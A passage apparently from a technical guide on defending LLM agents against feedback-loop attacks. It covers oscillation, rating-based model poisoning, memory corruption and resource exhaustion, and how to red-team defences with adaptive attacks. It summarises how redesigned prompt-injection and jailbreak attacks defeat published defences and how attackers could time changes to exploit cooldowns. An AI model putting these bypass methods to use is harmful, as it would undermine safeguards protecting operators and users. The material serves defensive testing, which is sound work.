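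**Systems that learn from use.** When a company trains its model on users' ratings, the ratings are the measurement and the next version of the model is the action. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrated an attack by a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. The prompts made the model give the attacker's preferred answer some of the time, and the attacker rated those answers well and the others badly. After training on a few hundred such examples, the model was more likely to give the preferred answer to other people, even when the training data also contained honest ratings.

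This attack pushes the model in one direction, so the result resembles state corruption more than oscillation. The delay is the time until the next round of training, and the harm lasts until someone retrains the model or restores an earlier version. An attacker could in principle reverse the ratings between rounds, but a lasting change is probably more useful to them.

Routers can have the same weakness. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a router's past decisions may become training data for its next version, so an attacker who sends many requests and sees which model answers them might bias that training. The paper does not test this claim.

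**Groups of interacting agents.** Each agent's actions change what the others observe, so a group can form a loop that nobody designed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from different organisations that all respond to the same market or reputation signal. Each response then becomes part of the signal the next agent reads. For example, if many companies' purchasing agents buy early when stocks look low, a few large orders from one outsider could make stocks look low to all of them. No single company could find this loop by inspecting its own system.

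Reid and colleagues cite a study in which a single persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate between language model agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group moved towards a false answer. However, the agents converged on an error rather than swinging between positions.

The usual example of a runaway loop is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues describe it as an unexpected feedback loop among trading algorithms. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that later research found the algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The algorithms were also much simpler than today's agents, so the crash is weak evidence about how often language-model agents would form such loops or how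 easily an outsider could start one. It is better evidence about how fast a loop can run. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition favours automated traders that act much faster than their human supervisors, which leaves the supervisors little time to intervene.

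## Limit how fast and how far the system may change

An outsider can exploit a feedback loop most easily when a small manipulation causes a large and immediate change. Operators have five common ways to make manipulation harder or limit its effect. Each one also slows the system's response to real events, and some give the attacker a new way to attack.

| Measure | Swings it stops | Cost to honest adaptation |
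|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis: separate thresholds for switching on and off | Switching caused by small movements around one threshold | The system ignores real changes that are too small |
| Smoothing: acting on an average instead of the latest reading | Short spikes | The system notices every real change later |
| Cooldown: a minimum time between changes | Rapid repeated switching | A wrong setting stays until the cooldown ends |
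| Limits on the size of a change | Jumps from one extreme to the other | A large and correct change takes several steps |
| Fixed fallback setting | Swings that continue despite the other measures | The system stops adapting until someone restarts it |

### The purchasing assistant's order checks

The purchasing assistant's checks become strict at five mismatched invoices an hour, and three is normal. If mismatches arrive at random, about 18% of hours will have five or more without any attacker.

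With hysteresis, the checks could become strict at eight mismatches an hour and relax at three. Mismatches would then reach eight by chance only about 1% of the time, and an outsider would need five false invoices instead of two to trigger strict checks. However, a real fraud that added four mismatches an hour might never trigger them. Setting the lower threshold too low would also be a mistake, because checks that relaxed only after an hour with no mismatches would stay strict for about six hours on average after every alarm.

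*Eureka*, a design for a system of research agents, includes a proof about how far apart the thresholds should be. *Eureka* (2026) assumes that the measurement is never wrong by more than an amount η and that the true value moves by at most ρ per step. With a single threshold, even tiny errors can cause a switch at every step. If the gap between two thresholds is more than 2η, opposite switches are at least this many steps apart:

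(upper threshold − lower threshold − 2η) / ρ

For thresholds of eight and three, an error of at most one invoice and a drift of at most one invoice an hour, this gives three hours. An attacker who sends five invoices at once breaks the assumption about drift, so hysteresis no longer guarantees that timing. But the proof also shows, without that assumption, that each switch after the first requires the count to move by at least the gap minus 2η, which is three invoices here.

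Smoothing raises the price further. Once an hour, the software could calculate:

new average = 0.25 × latest count + 0.75 × old average

An outsider who adds two false invoices every other hour would make this average vary between about 3.9 and 4.1, below the threshold of five. To raise it to five in a single hour, the outsider would have to add eight false invoices. But if a real fraud raised the count to nine an hour, the average would not pass five until the second hourly reading.

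Too much delay can also create swings. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a correction that arrives too late can sustain or even amplify them, because it responds to conditions that have already changed.

A cooldown has a less obvious weakness because it prolongs each change an attacker causes. With four hours between changes, the checks can change at most six times a day, compared with 24 under the original attack. But two false invoices now cause four hours of strict checks instead of one, so an outsider could keep the checks strict half the time with six invoices a day instead of 24. Worse, once the checks relax, they can't tighten again for four hours, which gives the attacker a safe period to submit the bad invoice.

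The operator can remove that safe period by applying the cooldown only to changes that relax the checks. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) uses a similar exception for an agent that chooses routes. The agent normally commits to a route for a time, but a possible breach of a safety margin can override the commitment. The purchasing assistant could then tighten its checks at any time. An outsider could still keep them strict almost permanently by sending twelve invoices a day, so the exception suits a company that would rather pay late than pay a fraudster.

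The table compares the rules, assuming exactly three genuine mismatches in every hour.

| Rule | False invoices needed to make checks strict | How long the checks stay strict |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at five | 2 | 1 hour |
| Hysteresis, with thresholds at eight and three | 5 | 1 hour |
| Smoothing, with a threshold at five | 8 | 1 hour |
| One threshold and a four-hour cooldown | 2 | 4 hours |
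| Hysteresis and a four-hour wait before relaxing | 5 | 4 hours |

The last rule protects best against a bad invoice, but each false invoice causes 48 minutes of delay, compared with 30 under the original rule. The operator could make the attack harder by counting each supplier at most once an hour, so that the attacker would need invoices from five suppliers.

Limits on the size of a change reduce what the attacker gains from each alarm. Suppose the assistant always sends between 10% and 100% of orders to a person, and this share can move by at most 30 percentage points an hour. An alarm lasting one hour would raise the share from 10% to 40%, so most honest orders would still go through without delay. But in a real fraud, the share would take three hours to reach 100%. The 10% minimum helps against bad orders sent during quiet periods. If the software picks orders at random and the reviewers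 recognise bad ones, they have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of catching at least one of seven.

If the setting keeps changing despite these limits, the system can switch to a fixed fallback. After four changes in a day, for example, the assistant could stop adjusting the setting and send a person every order that exceeds $1,000 or uses new bank details. An attacker can trigger the fallback deliberately, so the company needs one that it can work with for hours.

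Some systems fall back on their most recent settings instead. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model helps divide power among communication channels. If the model fails, the software keeps the last valid settings, so the system stops adapting but continues to work. This is sensible for an ordinary outage, but during an attack the last settings may be the ones the attacker wanted.

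### How an autoscaler combines these measures

The Kubernetes autoscaler takes no action when the measured load is within 10% of its target, which *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* (Kubernetes, 2025) describes as a form of hysteresis. By default, it adds copies of an application without a waiting period but never goes below the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes.

This prevents a short quiet spell from removing copies that the application will soon need again. It does not stop the variant of the Yo-Yo attack that keeps the bill high, because bursts at least every five minutes would keep the number of copies at its peak. A shorter window would reduce that cost, but Huawei Cloud's *HPA Scale-in Stabilization Window* warns that too short a window makes the software repeatedly delete and recreate copies.

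Operators can also limit how many copies the autoscaler removes at a time. In one example from the documentation, the autoscaler can remove four copies or 10% of them each minute, whichever is more. Going from 80 copies to 10 would then take 14 minutes, and the company would pay for the extra copies during that time.

### Let the model propose and fixed code decide

When a language model adjusts the setting, the limits have to be enforced outside the model, as spending caps are. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes such a design for mobile networks at Ericsson. The model can only propose raising a threshold, lowering it or leaving it alone, and has to give a reason. Fixed code calculates the size of the change and applies a maximum step, a floor, a ceiling and a cooldown. It also limits the number of changes during each alert and uses hysteresis to decide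 when an alert starts and ends. In extreme cases, the system can stop using the model and follow fixed rules.

If the purchasing assistant worked this way, with at most three changes per alert of up to 20 percentage points each, an attacker who took over the model with planted text could lower the share of reviewed orders by at most 60 points during one alert. But each new alert restores the allowance, so an attacker who could start and end alerts could make more changes. A daily limit on changes would prevent this. Demirel and colleagues tested their design in network simulations without an attacker.

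In September 2026, Ahmad and colleagues did test a design of this kind against attacks. Their system protects a network that carries both urgent alarms and routine data. A planner, which may be a set of rules or a language model, watches the traffic and proposes one of six actions, such as limiting a device's traffic or isolating the device. Because the design treats the planner as untrusted, a fixed rule-checker, called a governor, accepts a proposal only if it meets five conditions. The table lists these conditions and how many proposals each one rejected in an ordinary run with a language model as the planner.

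| Condition | What the rule-checker requires | Rejected, of 51 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The action is on the list and its values are in range | 19 |
| Safe for protected traffic | The action does not restrict urgent traffic | 5 |
| Enough capacity | Protected services keep a reserve of bandwidth | 0 |
| Stable | At least 500 milliseconds have passed since the last approved action on the same part of the network | 0 |
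| Proportionate | The evidence justifies an action this severe | 14 |

For the last condition, the rule-checker gives each action an impact score from 0 (monitoring) to 4 (isolation) and compares it with:

maximum of 1 and (4 × severity × confidence)

Severity runs from 0 to 1. Confidence is 1 when measurement uncertainty is 0.5 or less, and falls steadily to 0 as uncertainty rises to 1. If severity is 1 and uncertainty is 0.6, confidence is 0.8 and the limit is 3.2. The planner could then request closer inspection, which scores 3, but could not isolate a device. The rule-checker signs each approved action, and a separate program verifies the signature before changing the network's settings.

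The test bed had three small wireless devices and one enforcement node, a Raspberry Pi 5 computer. To simulate an oscillation attack, the researchers sent proposals straight to the rule-checker at twice the rate that the cooldown allowed. The rule-checker rejected 149 of 300, almost exactly the expected half. In every test, 99% of its decisions took less than 0.13 milliseconds. The rejections are good evidence that the cooldown works as programmed, but because the test bypassed the planner, it doesn't show whether an outsider could make the planner produce those proposals.

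Each approved change took an average of 2.6 milliseconds to take full effect. A separate attack timed to hit these windows got an average of about 1,279 bytes through each time. Ahmad and colleagues describe this attack as only partly contained. In a third attack, they hid the alarms of two devices from the planner. The uncertainty measure rose to 0.6, indicating a problem, but the limit on severe actions had little effect because the apparent threat was low.

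Under attack, the rule-checker admitted 87% of proposals when the planner used rules and 48% when it used a language model. The lower rate doesn't mean that the language model was more dangerous, because in the oscillation test both planners had the same 149 rejections, but the rule-based planner also made about 300 proposals of its own and the language model made only nine.

The researchers did not measure service under attack, with or without the rule-checker. They measured the regularity of the alarms only in ordinary runs of about 30 minutes. In those runs, 99% of alarms arrived at most 7.3 milliseconds later than the normal interval with the rule-based planner and the rule-checker, and at most 7.0 milliseconds later without the rule-checker. The rule-checker therefore did little harm in normal use, but how much it protects the alarms during an attack is unknown.

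### What a cooldown leaves exposed

An attacker who knew about the 500-millisecond cooldown would have no reason to push twice as fast as it allows. If the attacker could make the planner propose a valid, proportionate change once per cooldown, a case the paper did not test, the rule-checker would admit every one, up to 7,200 an hour. The residual windows would then fill 2.6 of every 500 milliseconds, or about 0.5% of the time.

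The attacker could do much more harm during the rest of the cooldown. They could behave badly until the system imposes a strict setting, behave well until it relaxes, and then behave badly again. Each new setting is out of date almost as soon as it takes effect, and the system cannot correct it for the remaining 497 milliseconds of the cooldown. In the worst case, the system is in the wrong setting about 99% of the time, even though every change was correct when the planner proposed it.

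Changing the length of the cooldown would not alter this share much, because a shorter cooldown means more switches but shorter periods in the wrong setting, and a longer one means fewer switches but longer periods. A cooldown is therefore most useful where the switch itself uses a lot of resources, as when a router makes a new model reread a whole conversation. Where the harm comes from being in the wrong setting, the operator needs to make the push harder or keep a minimum level of protection in place at all times.

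Randomising the cooldown could help if the attacker can't see which setting is in force. Yang, Gerla and Sanadidi (2004) proposed this in *Defense against low-rate TCP-targeted denial-of-service attacks* to counter the internet attack that Kuzmanovic and Knightly had timed to a fixed one-second pause. Randomising would help less with the purchasing assistant, because a supplier can see when payments slow down and doesn't need to predict the change.

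The cooldown in Ahmad and colleagues' design also covers rollbacks, so the system can't immediately undo a mistaken action. A half-second wait may be harmless, but an operator who uses a cooldown of minutes or hours should exempt a return to a known safe setting.

### A controller that learns to damp oscillation

Operators could also train a controller to counter the swings. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (Arnold, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) tests this in simulations of solar inverters, which adjust their output when the local voltage changes. The simulated attacker alters the settings of some inverters so that the voltage swings, and the controller adjusts the others to compensate.

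Training rewarded the controller for reducing the swings and penalised it for every change of setting and for moving far from the defaults. Regardless of what it learned, the controller could shift the inverters' response curves by at most 10% of the normal voltage, and the settings changed more slowly than the inverters' own filters reacted.

The researchers trained the controller against attackers who held between 10% and 40% of the inverter capacity in a simulated 37-node network. In the oscillation test they present, the attacker held 30%, and the controller greatly reduced the swings soon after they began. They show the reduction only in graphs and don't quantify it. The attacker kept the same altered settings throughout, so the test doesn't show how the controller would cope with an attacker who responded to it.

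The penalty for changing settings works somewhat like a cooldown, but it only discourages frequent changes during training. An operator who needs a guarantee still has to put a hard limit outside the learned controller. The method for measuring swings is easier to reuse. It filters out slow changes in voltage, squares what remains and averages it, so the result rises with the size of the swings. The purchasing assistant could use a similar measure to decide when to switch to its fallback.

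### When damping itself does harm

Internet routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach. In the 1990s, faulty links made some routes disappear and return repeatedly, and routers had to recalculate their paths each time. Route flap damping was meant to reduce this work by temporarily ignoring unstable routes. According to *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), it should prevent sustained oscillation without slowing updates to routes that are usually stable.

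In route flap damping, a router gives each route a penalty that rises whenever the route changes and halves every 15 minutes (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002, *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*). With Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points. The router ignores the route once the penalty exceeds 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls below 750. A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals is therefore out of use for more than 28 minutes.

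They found that even a route withdrawn once and then restored could be out of use for up to an hour. When a route disappears, routers try other paths and announce each one to their neighbours. In a small example with five interconnected routers, one withdrawal led to four messages to a neighbouring router. The neighbour counted the other routers' search for a path as further failures of the route and raised its penalty to nearly 2,500.

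Well-connected sites suffered most because they had more alternative paths. Many operators switched damping off. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. The table shows results from a week of measurements.

| Penalty at which the router ignores a route | Routes affected | Reduction in route updates |
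|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 90% of the affected routes but lost more than half of the reduction in updates. The higher thresholds still reduced updates because 3% of the routes accounted for 36% of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues advised manufacturers to keep their defaults so as not to disrupt existing networks. *BGPeek-a-Boo* (2021) reported that damping was still off by default on Cisco routers, among others.

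The purchasing assistant would make the same mistake if it counted a new mismatch each time a supplier resent an invoice during strict checks. The software should count one mismatch per order, however many copies arrive. Mao and colleagues similarly proposed that routers ignore the typical sequence of path changes after a failure.

Attackers can also use damping to harm someone else. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can fake route failures so that routers ignore a victim's routes. If the purchasing assistant applied strict checks to individual suppliers, a competitor could send faulty invoices in a supplier's name to delay that supplier's orders. The software should verify who sent an invoice before counting it against the supplier.

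The 2014 recommendations also suggest a test mode in which routers calculate penalties but don't ignore any routes. An operator could test a new order-checking rule the same way, running it alongside the current one for a few weeks and counting the honest orders it would have delayed.

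## Test each defence against an attacker who knows it

A trial run on ordinary traffic measures how much a defence burdens honest users, but not how well it stops attacks. Researchers often test this with a fixed set of known attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong because nobody designed those attacks to get around it.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

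| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the redesigned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks text by source, repeats the user's request or adds protective instructions | 95% or more; fixed attacks had scored as low as 1% on two of the three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100%; one of the three had reported 2% |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against the other three |
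| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95% against MELON; the attack bypassed Data Sentinel in every case |

The percentages are not comparable between rows, because the researchers mostly used each defence's own test. Secrecy did little to protect MELON. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

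The automated attacks on filters received the detector's confidence score after each try, an unusual advantage that a supplier with a hostile web page would not have. But people also broke the defences in all 40 challenges of a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded every time, so an operator should test with people as well as software.

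None of the twelve defences protects a budget, a memory store or an adjustable setting. The results apply most directly to defences that ask a model to recognise or ignore hostile text, such as document scanners and instructions not to save memories.

### Replies and later tests

Rules enforced outside the model may be harder to beat. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have mostly tested these defences with fixed attacks too. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence in Progent's favour, because the test used one attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

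*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. An attacking agent revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, software can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise a false claim about a supplier.

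Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks reused from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used a group of cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks on several models, including four versions of Gemini with its outside protections switched off. The agents found attacks that worked on models that had seemed robust, and every model was less resistant to more capable attackers. Operators should therefore repeat their tests as attackers' models improve, even if the defence has not changed.

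### What adaptation adds

Xu and colleagues compared *LoopTrap*, the adaptive attack that makes finished work look unfinished, with fixed strategies for resource exhaustion. They counted an attack as successful when the agent took at least twice its normal number of steps. The best fixed strategy for each agent succeeded on 71.7% of tasks. *LoopTrap* succeeded on 79% within five rounds and 86.3% within twenty. Each round allowed up to three tries, so five rounds could mean fifteen attempts.

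The effect on individual models can be larger than the average. Under the best fixed strategy, Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than Grok-4, with attacks succeeding on 62% of tasks compared with 88%. Under the adaptive attack, the two were almost equal, at 88% and 90%. A company that chose Gemini 3 Pro over Grok-4 because of the fixed test would have gained very little protection against the adaptive attack.

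The exact size of the gap is uncertain because two of the results are hard to reconcile. The best fixed strategy alone succeeded on 71.7% of tasks, but rotating through all ten, including that one, succeeded on only 56.7%, even though a single success in twenty rounds was enough to count. The experiment also included no defence, so it measures the value of adapting to an agent and a task, not to a spending cap.

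Adaptation made a much bigger difference against Blacklight, a stateful defence for image classifiers. Blacklight stores earlier queries and checks whether new ones resemble them, because an attacker usually has to send many similar images. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) tested two standard attacks on it in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. When the attacker learned by trial and error how to adjust them, one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 98% and the other's from 15% to 78%.

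The researchers also built their own defence, then retrained the attack and the defence in turn. Success rates rose and fell before levelling off. An operator who repairs a defence after a failed test should therefore redesign the attack again, because rerunning the old one would show only that the repair works against that attack.

### A test procedure

The following steps suit all three classes of attack. The tests should run on a copy of the system, with simulated payments and orders.

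1. Fix the defence's settings, and write down what the attacker knows, controls and can observe.
2. Measure ordinary work with the defence on and off.
3. Run known attacks unchanged, for comparison.
4. Redesign the attack against the defence.
5. Allow the same number of attempts with and without the defence, and choose that number in advance.
6. Record harm and lost work in the same runs.
7. Continue until delayed effects have had time to appear.

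The tester has to settle on the defence before designing the attack, because real attackers respond to whatever the operator has deployed. *MEMSAD* (2026) models memory poisoning as a game in which the defender first commits to a detection rule and the attacker then chooses the best response.

**What the attacker knows.** *TRIS* (2026), a defence against poisoned documents, distinguishes four levels of knowledge. The attacker may be unaware of the defence, know that it is in use, also know which model does the judging, or know the thresholds as well. *TRIS* tests only the two lowest levels. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker know the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights. This is a sensible default for operators, since agents often disclose their instructions. For the purchasing assistant,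 the testers should know the spending cap, the checking thresholds and the cooldown, but not the password to the memory store unless the test assumes a break-in.

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes a defence-adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, from an iterative-adaptive attacker, who refines the attack against it over repeated queries. A strong test uses an attacker who does both.

When redesigning an attack to test a defence, testers should treat each part of the defence as a possible target. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested a guard that keeps its own memory of what the user wants and uses a model to judge the agent's actions. The attacker knew the guard's prompts and criteria and could see which actions it blocked. The redesigned attacks targeted the guard's memory, its judge or both, and a version of the guard without special training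 performed much worse against them.

The attacker's goal in the test can be harmless. A model might refuse a harmful planted instruction because it recognises the harm, but still follow other planted instructions. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether planted text could make a model call a randomly chosen tool unrelated to the user's task. Testers of the purchasing assistant could check whether a supplier's page can make the assistant look up an irrelevant product or remember an invented fact.

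An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts the test allows. Narisetty and colleagues quote results from Anthropic for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be 99%. Some cases evidently resist repeated attempts, so an operator has to measure the success rate of a long attack and can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

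Published tests range from ten rounds, in the web-agent benchmark, to 5,000 queries per image, in the Blacklight study. The operator can choose how many attempts to test by estimating how often an outsider could reach the system. A supplier whose page the assistant reads fifty times a day has 1,500 attempts a month, though the supplier may learn little from each. Reporting the success rate after one, ten, a hundred and all attempts is useful, because a defence that only slows the attacker down may still give the operator time to notice the attack.

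**How long to run.** A memory test should continue past the next compaction and include the situation that would activate a dormant entry, such as a monthly report. If a stored entry causes harm in a fraction q of sessions, independently each time, the number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For a rate of 7.6%, that is 38 sessions. A test of an adjustable setting should cover many complete on-off cycles, and a test of a daily cap should cover at least one full simulated day.

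### Measure harm and lost usefulness together

A system that refuses every request would pass any test that counted only successful attacks. The right measures differ between the three classes.

| Attack | Harm | Lost usefulness | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Cost per session and per day with the cap in force | Honest tasks that fail or need a person | Cost without the cap |
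| State corruption | Share of attempts that lead to wrong behaviour over many later sessions | Useful facts that the agent fails to keep or use | Share of attempts written to memory |
| Oscillation | Share of time in the wrong setting | Delays to honest work | Number of switches |

**Cost at the cap and tasks lost.** With a cap of 5 times the normal cost and an attack on a tenth of orders, the purchasing assistant's daily bill rises by at most $49, but 100 orders may fail. If each failed order takes $5 of an employee's time, the failures cost about ten times as much as the extra tokens. The tester should run one attack that tries to make tasks fail and another that stays just below the cap so that tasks succeed at the highest possible price, because a single attack can't do both to the same order.

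Chen and colleagues report both token use and task success, so readers can see this trade-off. When there was no attack, DeepSeek completed 86% of tasks with their defence on and 83% with it off. Under some attacks, however, the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one, which an operator who looked only at the no-attack result would miss.

**Corruption from start to finish.** In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, Claude stored so few of the planted actions that testing only the complete chain would have produced little data on the later stages. An operator can test those stages by inserting a false entry directly into the store, then run the whole attack from the document onwards. The full run is still necessary because entries that survive the write controls may differ from those the tester inserted.

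Pulipaka and colleagues compared prompt defences by counting only what the models wrote, so their comparison doesn't measure how much those defences reduced harmful behaviour in later sessions.

**Time in the wrong setting.** The tester knows when each false or fraudulent invoice went in and can mark every hour as one that needed strict or normal checks. The measure is then:

hours in which the setting differed from the right one / total hours

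Counting switches would reward a long cooldown even if the system spent just as long in the wrong setting. The operator should report the hours when the setting was too strict, which delays honest suppliers, separately from the hours when it was too relaxed, which lets fraud through. The operator should also run the same test with the setting fixed. If a permanently normal setting leads to less harm under attack than the adaptive rule, the company may be better off without the rule.

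Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to grade attacks can be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Where possible, testers should count orders in the company's database and costs on the provider's bill instead of asking a model whether the attack worked. They should also record whether a user would have noticed the attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) treats concealment as part of the attacker's objective, because an attack that the user immediately notices is weaker.

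### What zero successes show

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 14% after 20 attempts, 7% after 40, 3% after 100 and 0.6% after 500. For more than about 50 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation.

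The bound applies only to the attack that the testers ran. Pulipaka and colleagues' original attack stored nothing in 500 attempts on GPT-5.4 with the optimised instructions, but the redesigned attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, more than four times the bound.

The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester sends the same text ten times in each of 50 documents, and the ten repeats always have the same result, the test provides only 50 independent attempts and the bound is about 6%. The 15,000 attacks on the output filter that produced no leak would give a bound of 0.02% if they were independent, but they probably were not, because the attacking agent developed new attempts from earlier ones.

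The measured success rate also depends on which cases are tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six kinds of adaptive attack on 40 cases, all of which were vulnerable without a defence. This is an efficient way to look for failures because it skips cases where attacks would have failed anyway. But the resulting success rate does not estimate how often attacks would work on ordinary tasks.

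A proof, such as the one for Das and colleagues' rule for blocking tools, can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Testers should therefore attack the assumptions. They could have an employee paste a supplier's text into a request and check whether the software labels the text as the employee's own words. They could also remove an entry's label to see whether the software treats the entry as trusted, and look for a tool that can send data but is missing from the blocked list.

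### How researchers tested the main defences

The table compares the test designs behind several of the defences already described, together with Blacklight.

| Defence | What the attacker knew | Redesigned against the defence? | Trials | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions against saving memories, Pulipaka and colleagues | The defended prompt | Yes, by automated search | 700 documents per model and defence | Models still saved memories on request |
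| Limits on saving memories, Das and colleagues | The search adapted to each defence | Yes, by automated search | 20 per result | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to between 71% and 89% |
| Combined memory checks, Gao and colleagues | Nothing about the defence | No | 1,227 cases, ten models | Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8% |
| Subtask budgets with recovery, Chen and colleagues | Nothing specific to the defence | No, attacks preset at four strengths | 127 tasks | With Qwen, no change in overall task success |
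| Limits on context and spending, Zhang and colleagues | The thresholds | Yes, but only in offline calculations | 41 replayed attacks and 7 redesigned ones | The growth limit stopped 2 of 1,050 normal runs |
| Rule-checker with a cooldown, Ahmad and colleagues | Not needed; proposals went straight to the rule-checker | No, pushed at a fixed rate | 300 proposals | Delays to alarms changed by less than a millisecond |
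| Blacklight, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Only the classifier's answers | Yes, by trial and error | 100 cases, up to 5,000 queries each | Accuracy stayed at 91.7% |

Running many trials doesn't make up for using a fixed attack. Gao and colleagues' 1,227 cases give a precise estimate of how their checks perform against those cases. Das and colleagues ran twenty trials, which give only a rough estimate, but their attacker had adjusted to the rule. The rough estimate is often more useful for choosing between defences, provided the difference between them is large.

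Measuring the effect on normal use would not have revealed Blacklight's weakness, because accuracy on ordinary images was the same whether attacks succeeded 0% or 98% of the time. Such a measurement could also miss a weakness in Ahmad and colleagues' cooldown. Before relying on the cooldown, an operator would need to time an attacker's changes to match it, send them through the planner and measure how long the network spends in the wrong setting.
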